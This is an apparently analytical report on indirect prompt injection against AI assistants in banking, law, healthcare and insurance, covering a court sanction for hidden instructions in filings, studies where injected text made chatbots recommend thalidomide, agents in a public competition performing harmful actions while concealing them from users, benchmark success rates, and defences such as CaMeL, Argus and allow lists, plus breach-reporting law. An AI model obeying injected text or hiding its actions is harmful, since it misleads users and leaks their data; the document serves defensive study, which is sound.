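All of this comes from the security vendor. Bunq is a named client and could easily contradict the story, so there is little reason to doubt that the demonstration took place. But a controlled demonstration does not show how often such attacks succeed. "Resolved" means that the attacks the two companies tried afterwards no longer worked, but a different attack could still succeed.

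### The Connecticut sanction

At Bunq, the target was the bank's customer. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, the targets were professionals who might use AI to read an opponent's papers, and the aim was to alter the advice they received.

The plaintiff, Matthew Elliott, had asked the court for a default ruling against the company, and the chief clerk had denied the request. On July 24, 2026, Elliott filed a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default". It contained hidden instructions for any AI model to treat the clerk's denial as an error that needed correcting. A second filing that day contained a shorter version of the instructions, Harris Beach Murtha reports.

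On July 31, Judge Walter Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him against concealing text. Elliott hid more text, and by the morning of the August 4 hearing his new filings contained a greeting to whoever found it and a link to a SpongeBob video. According to QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026), he told the judge that he had acted "as a dutiful citizen" in auditing the court's AI systems, and that the later messages were a joke.

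Spader did not find this credible. His August 6 order is titled *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026 WL 2323029). Berman (2026) quotes it at length in an article of the same name.

No rule mentioned what Elliott had done. Connecticut had amended its court rules only that June to deal with AI. The amendments require anyone who files a document to verify the citations and evidence that AI has produced (Ward, 2026, *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines*). They do not cover tampering with an AI's input, as Elliott had done. Judge Spader therefore relied on the court's inherent authority and on much older duties of good faith and candour. He compared hidden instructions to an *ex parte* communication, a private approach to the judge that the other side cannot hear or answer.

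Although the attempt affected no ruling, Spader held that it was wrong in itself, no matter whose software it was meant to mislead. He let the lawsuit continue but required Elliott to file everything on paper and in person, which he called "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct".

Whether paper filing reliably prevents prompt injection is disputed. The legal blog Alston Privacy describes prompt injection as an inherently digital tactic that paper filing will prevent. Elliott replied in an email to the news site 404 Media that light grey text could survive printing and reappear when a clerk scans the page. His objection is reasonable for grey text, but white text on white paper does not print.

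Spader found no American precedent, so he cited a Brazilian labour court's decision of May 12, 2026, using Google's Gemini to translate it. In that case, two lawyers had hidden white text in a petition to weaken the scrutiny it received, and the court's own AI flagged the text. The lawyers fared worse than Elliott, with a fine that Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* puts at $16,000.

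It is unclear whether Elliott's text would have worked on a lawyer's AI assistant. For *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When the reporters asked whether the filing contained an injection, it replied that it had noticed and ignored the text. This was one test, and a model's explanation of its own reasoning after a leading question is weak evidence. Other models may do worse. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) mentions earlier tests by lawyers in which some models pointed out hidden instructions and others did not.

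The sanction was possible because Elliott had a duty to the court. Everyone who files a document there certifies that they are acting in good faith, but the sender of a two-cent transfer makes no such commitment. Punishing the filer also does not excuse a lawyer who relies on a distorted summary. Spader wrote that lawyers are obliged "to know and to review what they feed into these systems", as well as what comes out.

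### Injected medical advice

Elliott's text changed nobody's advice, but an experiment with medical chatbots shows that injected text can greatly change the advice they give. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. In each of 12 scenarios, the attack promoted an unsuitable treatment, such as red ginseng for diabetes or, for nausea in pregnancy, thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

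Each conversation had six turns. When the patient asked for treatment in the third turn, software added a hidden instruction to the patient's message. Some instructions used details of the patient's condition to make the treatment seem reasonable, and others cited invented studies or guidelines. An attack succeeded if the model gave the unsafe recommendation in the fourth turn. Lee and colleagues ran every scenario on each model three times with the injection and three times without it, for a total of 216 conversations.

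The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%). Without an injection, the models gave a bad recommendation in 4 of 108. The attack succeeded every time against GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. It succeeded in 30 of 36 conversations with Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. The patient asked about safety at the fifth turn, which might have prompted the models to correct themselves, but the bad recommendation was still present at the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations.

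The paper's results for two severity levels appear to be swapped. It reports success in 33 of 36 trials of extremely harmful advice and 42 of 45 trials of high-harm advice. But it lists five extremely harmful scenarios, and running each three times on three models makes 45 trials. Both success rates exceed 90%, so the conclusion does not change.

A smaller follow-up in October 2025 tested the thalidomide scenario on larger models, five times each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended it in four of five runs. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

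The main limitation for a hospital is that Lee and colleagues put the instruction in the patient's own message, to imitate malicious code in a browser, rather than in a laboratory report or old record that the model retrieved. Models are supposed to give retrieved text less authority than a user's message, so the 94.4% figure does not estimate how often an instruction hidden in a medical record would succeed. The experiment does show that these models' medical safety training offered little protection once they had accepted the instruction.

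No clinician reviewed the advice either. Doctors would surely question thalidomide for a pregnant patient but might accept a slightly wrong dose. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a March 2026 study, provides some evidence on this. It covered 16 primary care clinics in Kenya whose record system included a model that gave clinicians recommendations. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations from the model in 115 of them. In 67 of those cases, the harmful recommendation also appeared in the final record.

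The Kenyan system was not under attack, and in 118 cases it fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes. But human readers kept fewer than half of its harmful recommendations out of the record. The same readers would review an injected recommendation that resembled an ordinary one. If it entered the record, the next doctor and the next assistant to retrieve it would see what looked like the clinic's own note.

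### The same breach with no attacker

An assistant can break a firm's rules without any injection. Microsoft customers can label emails and documents as confidential and write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from processing them. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows the rule working as intended. The author sent a labelled email about a fictitious project and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference to the project but could not disclose the content.

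In early 2026 the rule failed for two folders, and Copilot Chat read and summarised labelled emails in Sent Items and Drafts. Customers first reported the problem on January 21, and Microsoft's advisory CW1226324, dated February 3, attributed it to a "code issue". On February 10 Microsoft was still rolling out the fix across its servers and expected to finish by February 24. The fault may have existed for some time before anyone reported it.

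In its defence, Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, takes this to mean that users could see summaries only of content they already had permission to open. A firm would have much more to worry about if one employee's drafts had appeared in another's answers. The folders involved also limit the harm, since people generally know what is in their own drafts and sent mail.

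But the DLP rule that failed was meant to restrict what Copilot could process, whoever asked. Mailbox permissions already controlled who could read the emails. In the terms used above, Copilot's processing of them was use beyond purpose. Suppose a law firm had promised a client that no AI system would process its papers, and relied on the label to ensure this. The fault would have broken that promise even if nobody new read the papers. Office365ITPros insists that "a policy is a policy", while conceding that exposing a user's own drafts may be less serious.

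Microsoft's defence, that Copilot retrieved only what the employee was entitled to open, would also have been true of EchoLeak until Copilot put the data into an image address. A firm that excludes its most sensitive emails from Copilot also keeps them away from any instruction an outsider might plant. While the fault lasted, labelled emails in those two folders could enter Copilot's context alongside an outsider's text, so the firm had lost that safeguard without changing any setting. A compliance officer who found such an email summarised in a Copilot answer could not have told from the answer whether a coding error or a planted instruction was responsible.

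## How often injections succeed and which controls limit the damage

Published success rates for indirect prompt injection in 2026 range from 0% to 97%. The rate is the share of test attempts in which the injected instruction achieved its stated goal. Some models resist injection far better than others, but much of the variation comes from how researchers set up their tests.

### The 2026 measurements

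*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test, a three-week public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. Gray Swan AI, which sells AI security testing, ran the competition with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes.

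Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary job and let the participant write one piece of the text it would read. In one, the participant had to write a marketing email that made the agent mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it, so an employee who read only that answer would not learn of the attack.

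Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that call business tools, the kind closest to a bank's or hospital's assistant, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a screen and 2.5% for agents that write code. These rates exclude many harmful actions, because an attempt counted as a success only if the agent's answer also met other criteria, chiefly concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro did what the attacker wanted in roughly 16% of attempts, but its answer met the other criteria in only about half of those.

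Attacks that work on the strongest model often work on the others too. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their benchmark that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 and reran them on the other models, where 44 to 81% succeeded, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely have either advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. A skilled attacker may still do better, because the rates are averages that include clumsy attempts by beginners. Newer models have since replaced those in the test, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026.

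PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers more recent models and longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor took these tasks from GDPval, an existing collection of professional work, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in the field. The attacks aimed at data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems. Across the 21 models in the original test, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 2.4%. The rate was 7.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.0% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5.

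The margins of error are several percentage points wide, so the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 may be due to chance. The gap between Grok 4.5 and its successor Grok 4.7, at 33.3%, is too large to be due to chance. PromptArmor sells assessments of AI vendors and advertises its benchmark's high success rates, which gives it a reason to choose attacks that work.

The most specific test of a regulated task is *PIBench* (Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber, 2026), which tested 16 models on loan applications containing 53 different attacks. Most of the attacks tried to get a bad loan approved. Without added protection, the models withstood 93.2% of attacks on average. OpenAI's five models averaged 99.6% and Google's six averaged 85.3%.

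Roelofs and colleagues work for Taktile, which sells software for automated underwriting, so they have a commercial interest in finding the problem manageable. Some of their hardest cases also contain no instruction. One is a forged due-diligence report with an innocent explanation for every warning sign in the application. This is document fraud, which could also mislead a human underwriter.

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested how an injection's wording affects its success. They gave six models a fake secret and a web page to summarise. They counted an attack as successful if the model leaked the secret after reading the poisoned page but not after reading a clean one. OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted all ten kinds of openly worded attack. When Rahman and Kim presented the same leak as a routine technical step, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of trials overall, and in every trial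 with the two most effective versions. They then reworded one of those versions five times, and the success rate ranged from 0 to 100%.

Rahman and Kim wrote thirteen pages with new pretexts, and these failed in all 130 trials, which suggests that a page already known to work is valuable to an attacker. The test used GPT-4o, an old model, in an agent that took only one step. The consumer product ChatGPT resisted the researchers' pages in all 48 valid trials, though they could not determine which part of the product was responsible.

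### Why the rates cannot be compared

Two tests of the same model can give very different figures without either being wrong. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol found a failure rate of 3.77% on indirect attacks, while PromptArmor's result for the same model was 33.3%.

| Test | Attacker | Success means | What the publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | People who see the conversation and can retry | A harmful action, usually with no sign of it in the answer | AI security testing |
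| PromptArmor | Generated attacks based on real ones | Data theft, ransomware or unauthorised changes | AI vendor assessments |
| Roelofs and colleagues | 53 cases written by Taktile's staff | A risky applicant escapes the proper rating, or personal data leaks | Underwriting software |
| Rahman and Kim | Pages written by the researchers | A fake secret leaks | Nothing (university researchers) |

Repeated tries make an injection much more likely to succeed. In the public competition, injections against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the results. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and at least once in all 37 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which success rates were near 100% after repeated tries at the same target.

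AI developers also differ in how many attempts their published results cover. According to a mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic published results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker, argues that each success rate should be reported with the number of attempts.

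*AutoPI* also warns that testing with a fixed set of attacks mostly measures resistance to those attacks. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, for example, Nassi (2026) tested nine commercial agents, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, with 30 trials each. Plain injected commands succeeded in at most 3% of trials, while instructions that lay dormant until a condition chosen by the attacker was met succeeded in 43 to 83%. A firm that had tested these agents only with plain commands would have thought them nearly safe.

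A fair comparison would change only the model and still let the attacker adapt. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes such a method, based on a study of 14 models. Until developers adopt something similar, a firm choosing between two products should compare only results from the same test, preferably one run in its own workflow.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

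Success rates don't measure how often people attempt real attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. It confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other search services brought the total to about 15,400.

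Few of these injections resembled the data thefts that researchers demonstrate. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to improve or damage somebody's reputation. The most common template was an instruction to produce random numbers, which might spoil a summary but doesn't steal data. In the main crawl, site operators had planted 81% of the injections on their own pages, and less than 2% were in visitors' comments.

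About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Khodayari and colleagues tested the injections in 5,200 trials on 13 models. Some smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which gives the model clues about where text came from. Firms that convert documents to plain text before giving them to a model may therefore make injections more effective.

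The search covered only public web pages, whereas much of the outside text that banks and law firms handle arrives by email or upload. It also matched only familiar phrases, so it would miss a careful attack written for one target.

Three other reports describe hostile use. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts, found in March, with hidden instructions meant to mislead the company's AI-based detection of malicious code. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 13, 2026) reports that criminals were developing injection tools to use against AI agents. Together with the phishing emails that Barracuda found, these reports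 are strong evidence of criminal interest, but they do not establish how many firms have lost data or money.

A real attack must also reach the model, and most laboratory tests skip this step by giving the model the poisoned text directly. Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, point out that ordinary questions rarely retrieve an injection unless the attacker has designed it for retrieval. Their method adds a fragment of text to get the attack retrieved, so a large document store gives only limited protection. The store gives no protection when an employee asks for a summary of the document that contains the attack.

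### Repeated exposure

Even a small success rate can add up. Suppose an assistant reads *n* attacks, each of which has the same probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. The probability that one attack fails is 1 − *p*, so the probability that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Other values give:

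| Success rate per attack | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks | 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 99% | almost 100% |

Here *n* is the number of attacks the model reads, which is usually far smaller than the number of documents. If a hospital receives 1,000 referral letters and two contain an injection, *n* is 2. At a 0.1% success rate per attack, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.2%.

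The independence assumption may not hold. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that every attack has a 0.1% chance of working, or that one wording in a thousand works every time and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who sends the same email 1,000 times has only a 0.1% chance of success, because a wording that fails once will keep failing. But if the wording works, it will probably work on every employee who uses the same assistant, causing many incidents at once.

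Attackers who vary their wording can succeed more often than they would if each try were independent. The five rewordings that Rahman and Kim tried had an average success rate of 52%. At that rate, independent tries would give a 77% chance of at least one success in two tries and 89% in three. The actual figures were 82% and 96%, because an attacker working through a short list doesn't repeat a wording that has already failed.

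In the public competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, as they would if the success rate were constant. For several models, however, successes rose faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an attack that worked and started reusing it.

A firm testing its own system would need about 3,000 independent attacks, all of them failing, to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1%. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of attacks can consist of one attack repeated many times, so 3,000 entries in a vendor's test report may amount to far fewer independent tests.

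### Marking and filtering untrusted text

Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Marking and filtering are probabilistic.

In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) compared several defences using one agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and issued commands to a Linux computer. They ran each scenario five times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once.

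| Defence | Attack scenarios defended | False alarms on harmless tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | – | 98.4% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 2.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Order to ignore instructions in tool results | 3.6% | 0% | 100% |
| DataSentinel (a filter) | 22.2% | 20.9% | 100% |
| CaMeL (separates planning from reading) | 54.8% | 4.7% | 77.0% |
| Argus (enforcement in the operating system) | 61.1% | 0% | 98.2% |

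Kashyap and colleagues built Argus, so they had an interest in the last row.

Microsoft's version of marking, Spotlighting, puts random markers around outside text, inserts a special character throughout it, or encodes it. The developer then uses the system prompt to tell the model not to obey any instructions in the marked text.

Roelofs and colleagues found that marking raised the average defence rate on loan applications from 93.2% to 97.7%. It caused no false alarms in 400 runs on harmless applications, including one from a business called Injection Molding Specialists. Most of the remaining failures involved sophisticated attacks inside uploaded documents. In another test, on GPT-5.1, marking made no difference. The attacks in that test resembled ordinary operating guidance, whereas many of the loan attacks were blunt commands that most models already resisted.

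Rahman and Kim's results are closer to the second finding. They gave untrusted text its own input channel in a small open model, and attacks succeeded in 38.8% of trials, compared with 21.2% without the channel. These were single runs, so the channel may not have increased the success rate, but it clearly did not prevent the attacks. SecAlign, a version of the model trained to ignore injections, blocked a standard attack in all 20 trials but leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials with the reworded attacks. Ye and colleagues found that a model may respond to how a passage sounds, regardless of its label.

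More training is not always better, either. Zorz reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

Rahman and Kim used GPT-4o mini as a filter and told it to look for instructions to disclose a secret. It caught all 80 reworded attacks and raised no false alarms on clean pages. They call this result an upper bound because they had told the filter exactly what to look for. DataSentinel, which was not told this, protected the agent in 22.2% of scenarios and raised false alarms on 20.9% of harmless tasks.

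Nassi found that existing filters performed poorly against dormant instructions, but that training on examples helped a lot. His own filter, DeFuse, cut successful attacks from 34.3% to 3.0% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, an insurer that receives 2,000 harmless documents a day would have to review about 100 of them by hand or leave them unread.

### Narrower permissions

An assistant cannot disclose a file it cannot open or make a payment with a credential that only allows reading. This protection is deterministic and does not depend on recognising the attack. Labels that keep files away from Copilot work the same way, although they can fail, as the 2026 fault with labelled emails showed.

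These tests did not measure narrower permissions as a separate control. Removing a permission protects only the data or actions it covered, and the assistant can no longer use them for legitimate work. A hospital can stop an assistant that summarises a referral from opening other patients' records with little loss of usefulness, but a firm that wants its assistant to search all past cases must let it read them all. *DelegateGuard* proposes tying permissions to a single task, which fits better than tying them to a job title.

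Firms should protect client data with access permissions rather than rely on confidentiality instructions in a prompt, because a small change in wording can make those instructions much less effective. When Rahman and Kim removed GPT-4o's confidentiality policy, the success rate of reworded attacks rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. A policy that listed forbidden behaviours and prohibited disclosure "in any form" reduced the success rate to zero. When they deleted "in any form" and kept the list, the rate rose to 48.8%.

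### Separating reading from acting

Some designs accept that a model may obey an injection and make sure that the model reading outside text has no power to act. CaMeL is the best known. In outline, it works as follows:

1. A planning model receives the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes the sequence of tool calls.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and returns only what the plan calls for, such as a summary or an invoice number. It has no tools.
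3. Ordinary software runs the plan, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks every tool call against the firm's rules.

Text in an email therefore cannot add a step to the plan. If the user asked for a summary, the email cannot trigger a payment. The email can still supply false values. If the plan is to pay whatever account appears on an invoice, a forged account number fits the plan, and only a rule in step 3 can stop the payment. A summary can also leave out a drug allergy without breaking any rule.

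Rahman and Kim built a simplified version that kept the secret from the reader and the page from the planner. None of 80 reworded attacks succeeded, and the agent produced an adequate summary in nine of ten clean runs. They call this the friendly case because the plan did not depend on the contents of the page.

CaMeL did much worse in tests by Kashyap and colleagues, defending 54.8% of scenarios and completing 77% of tasks. Part of the difference is that 15 scenarios put the malicious instruction in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design. The tasks were also less predictable. An agent that repairs software often has to read an error message before it can decide what to do next, and a plan written in advance handles this poorly. Office tasks also vary in predictability, so a fixed plan suits "summarise this contract" but not "deal with the complaints in this inbox".

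To adopt this design, a firm that builds its own assistant would also have to rewrite the part that manages tool calls, and a firm that buys a finished product depends on the vendor to do it. Microsoft has developed a related design called FIDES, which controls where information from each source may go.

### Restricting outbound destinations

An allow list guarantees that data cannot go directly to an unapproved address, however the attacker disguises it. No attack succeeded against one in Rahman and Kim's test, a result they acknowledge follows from the definition. Data can still leave through an approved service, as it did in EchoLeak.

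How well a short list of approved destinations works depends on the assistant's job. An assistant that answers questions about hospital records may need to contact only a handful of systems. A law firm's assistant that writes to clients, courts and opponents needs to reach new addresses every week, so a short list would constantly block its work, and a list long enough to avoid that would give little protection. Rahman and Kim did not measure how often a short list is practical in real work.

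Checking the content of outgoing data is a weaker alternative. The first filter tested looked for the exact secret, and leaks continued in half the trials when the model disguised it. An improved filter reversed a set of known disguises and stopped those leaks completely, but it failed in every trial against a disguise deliberately left out of the set. Data loss prevention rules that search for account numbers have the same limitation.

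### Human approval

Microsoft asks for the user's explicit consent where it cannot adequately detect or block a harmful action. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Whether this prevents harm depends on what the user sees and how carefully they read it.

Results from the public competition suggest that an approver should not rely on the agent's own account of its actions. When Claude Opus 4.5 carried out a harmful action, its final answer met the attacker's remaining criteria, chiefly concealment, about 24% of the time, compared with about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An approval screen is therefore safer if ordinary software fills in the recipient, amount and attachments directly from the tool call.

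Reviewers find it hard to keep reading carefully. In the Kenyan clinics, more than half of the model's harmful recommendations also appeared in the final record, even though the clinicians were making medical decisions, not approving routine requests. Requiring approval probably works best for a few consequential actions, such as paying a new supplier or emailing someone outside the firm for the first time. If a firm requires it for every search, it will lose most of the time the assistant was supposed to save, and its staff will soon approve everything.

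### Enforcement below the model

Argus works beneath the agent, in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program must make a request to the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. An agent that steals a file has to make some of these requests, however the attacker words the instruction.

Argus records the task the user gave and checks the agent's requests against it. It uses fixed rules for the clear cases and a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for the rest. If a request does not fit the task, Argus stops only the program or connection responsible and notifies the agent, which can then find another way to finish. After ten interventions, Argus ends the session. An administrator can add Argus to an existing agent without changing its code.

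Argus reduced the attack success rate for all four models that Kashyap and colleagues tested, from 97.3% to 38.9% for GPT-5.1, from 55.9% to 27.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 56.8% to 36.9% for GLM-5.2, and from 8.1% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7. The two GPT-5.1 percentages appear to cover different numbers of scenarios, 111 and 126, so that drop is approximate. No attack switched Argus off. The agents completed nearly as many tasks with Argus as without it, but it raised false alarms on 27.9% of harmless tasks with GLM-5.2.

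Argus did best against attacks that started unfamiliar programs or sent credentials to strange addresses. Attacks through files, web pages and search results were harder to stop, because stealing a document and reading it for a legitimate summary can begin with the same request to the kernel. On those attacks, Argus and the model together defended only 20 to 47% of scenarios for every model except Claude Opus 4.7. Argus is also partly probabilistic, because a small model judges unclear cases.

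The design suits agents that run commands on a Linux machine the firm controls. Customers cannot install it on the vendor servers that run Copilot or Agentforce. If an agent uses an outside payment service to move money, the kernel handles a connection to an approved service but has no record of which invoice prompted the transfer. An assistant that gives a client bad advice may make no unusual request to the kernel.

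## What the law requires firms to record and report

The breach and record-keeping rules for banks, hospitals, insurers and law firms do not mention prompt injection. Most of them require some form of activity log, but few clearly require a record of what the model read and wrote. Several rules excuse a firm from notifying people only if it can show that their data was probably not compromised, and after a suspected injection a firm can rarely show this with an activity log.

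### Patient records in the United States

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health insurers, hospitals and most other healthcare providers. It also covers their "business associates", the companies that handle patient data for them. An AI vendor that processes a hospital's records is normally a business associate.

HIPAA's audit-controls standard is a single sentence requiring mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in any system that holds or uses electronic patient data. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, describes audit trails as records of what users and software processes did (HHS, 2017). HIPAA's Security Rule does not specify which events to log (*HIPAA Audit Controls Standard (45 CFR 164.312(b))*, from the compliance site d3rx). HHS proposed a more detailed rule in January 2025, but in July 2026 *Technical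 safeguards* in the eCFR, the government's regularly updated online copy of the regulations, still opened with the old wording.

A hospital could therefore probably meet the standard with a log showing that an assistant opened forty charts, even if the log left out the referral letter containing the instruction to open them. HIPAA also requires a unique identifier for each user, but that identifier is much less informative when an assistant works under a specialist's login.

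The breach rules demand more evidence. If anyone acquires, accesses, uses or discloses patient data in a way the privacy rules do not permit, the hospital must presume a breach unless it can demonstrate a low probability that the data was compromised. HHS's *Breach Notification Rule* requires a risk assessment of at least four factors:

1. what the data was, and how easily someone could identify the patients from it;
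2. who used or received it;
3. whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it;
4. how far the hospital has reduced the risk.

Suppose an injected instruction made an assistant write a diagnosis into the address of an image. The data is sensitive, and the recipient is an unknown attacker from whom the hospital can't expect a written promise to delete it. The hospital's best argument is on the third factor, where a record showing that the image request never went out would be strong evidence. The hospital has the burden of proof, and without such a record it will struggle to show a low probability that the data was compromised. It must also put each assessment in writing, including those that conclude no notice is necessary, and keep it for at least six years, according to d3rx's *Four-Factor Breach Risk Assessment*.

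The hospital must notify patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days at the latest. d3rx's *Breach of Unsecured PHI* stresses that the 60 days start when the hospital discovers the breach, not when it finishes investigating. AccountableHQ's *HIPAA Omnibus Final Rule Breach Notification* explains that a breach also counts as discovered on the day the hospital would have known of it with reasonable diligence, so leaving logs unread does not extend the deadline.

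The number of patients affected determines when the hospital must tell HHS and whether it must tell the media. If a breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must tell HHS when it tells the patients. If more than 500 of them live in one state, it must also tell the media there. It can report smaller breaches to HHS up to 60 days after the end of the calendar year. This threshold is hard to apply when an assistant has access to every chart, unless the hospital knows which ones it opened. If the hospital knows only that the assistant could have opened any of them, it has no sound basis for choosing a number below 500, even if the assistant opened just forty.

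### Personal data in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security appropriate to the risk but does not specify which events to log. Firms must record every personal data breach, including those too minor to report. The record must cover the facts, the effects and the remedy, in enough detail for a regulator to check the firm's decision on whether to report the breach.

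A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to personal data being destroyed, lost or altered, or being disclosed or accessed without authorisation. The firm must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If that risk is high, the firm must also tell the people affected without undue delay.

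The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, considers a firm aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A strange answer from an assistant would not normally meet that standard, so the firm can investigate briefly first. It can also report in stages, which helps when it has confirmed the injection but does not yet know whose data the assistant read.

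The GDPR also limits how much personal data a firm can log. Firms may keep only what they need, and only for as long as they need it. A content record copies every email and file that an assistant reads, so a firm that keeps one must be able to justify its scope and set a date for deleting it.

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the reporting rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Firms would have 96 hours to report, and the duty to notify the authority would focus on higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, also from the Parliament, adds that firms would report cybersecurity and data incidents through a single point.

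These proposed changes had not become law by the summer of 2026. Noerr's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the data-law part was still awaiting agreement in June, and Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that Parliament listed it as awaiting a committee decision after amendments on July 27. Until Parliament and the Council adopt a change, firms must follow the 72-hour rule. For many suspected injections, the higher threshold would matter more than the extra day, because a firm that found no sign that data had left its systems might no longer have to notify the authority.

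### Banks, insurers and brokers

Banks, insurers and investment firms in the EU must also comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025. They must record all incidents affecting their information technology and log events such as access, system changes and network traffic. Each firm sets its own retention period for these logs.

Firms must report only major incidents. An incident is major if it affects critical services and meets one of two further tests. Either someone maliciously gains unauthorised access to the firm's systems in a way that may lead to data loss, or the incident crosses at least two other thresholds, such as those for the number of clients affected or for costs (€100,000).

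The firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If it classifies the incident after those 24 hours, the notice is due within four hours of classification. The four-hour limit is short, but most of the investigation happens before the firm classifies the incident. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report.

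Since May 2022, American banks have had to notify their main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a "notification incident" has occurred. Such an incident must do actual harm to a computer system or the information in it, and must have materially disrupted the bank's operations or business or be reasonably likely to do so. A theft like the one EchoLeak made possible would often fall outside this rule, however sensitive the emails, because the bank would keep working normally. But separate federal guidance from 2005 calls for banks to notify their regulator as soon as possible when someone gains unauthorised access to sensitive customer information.

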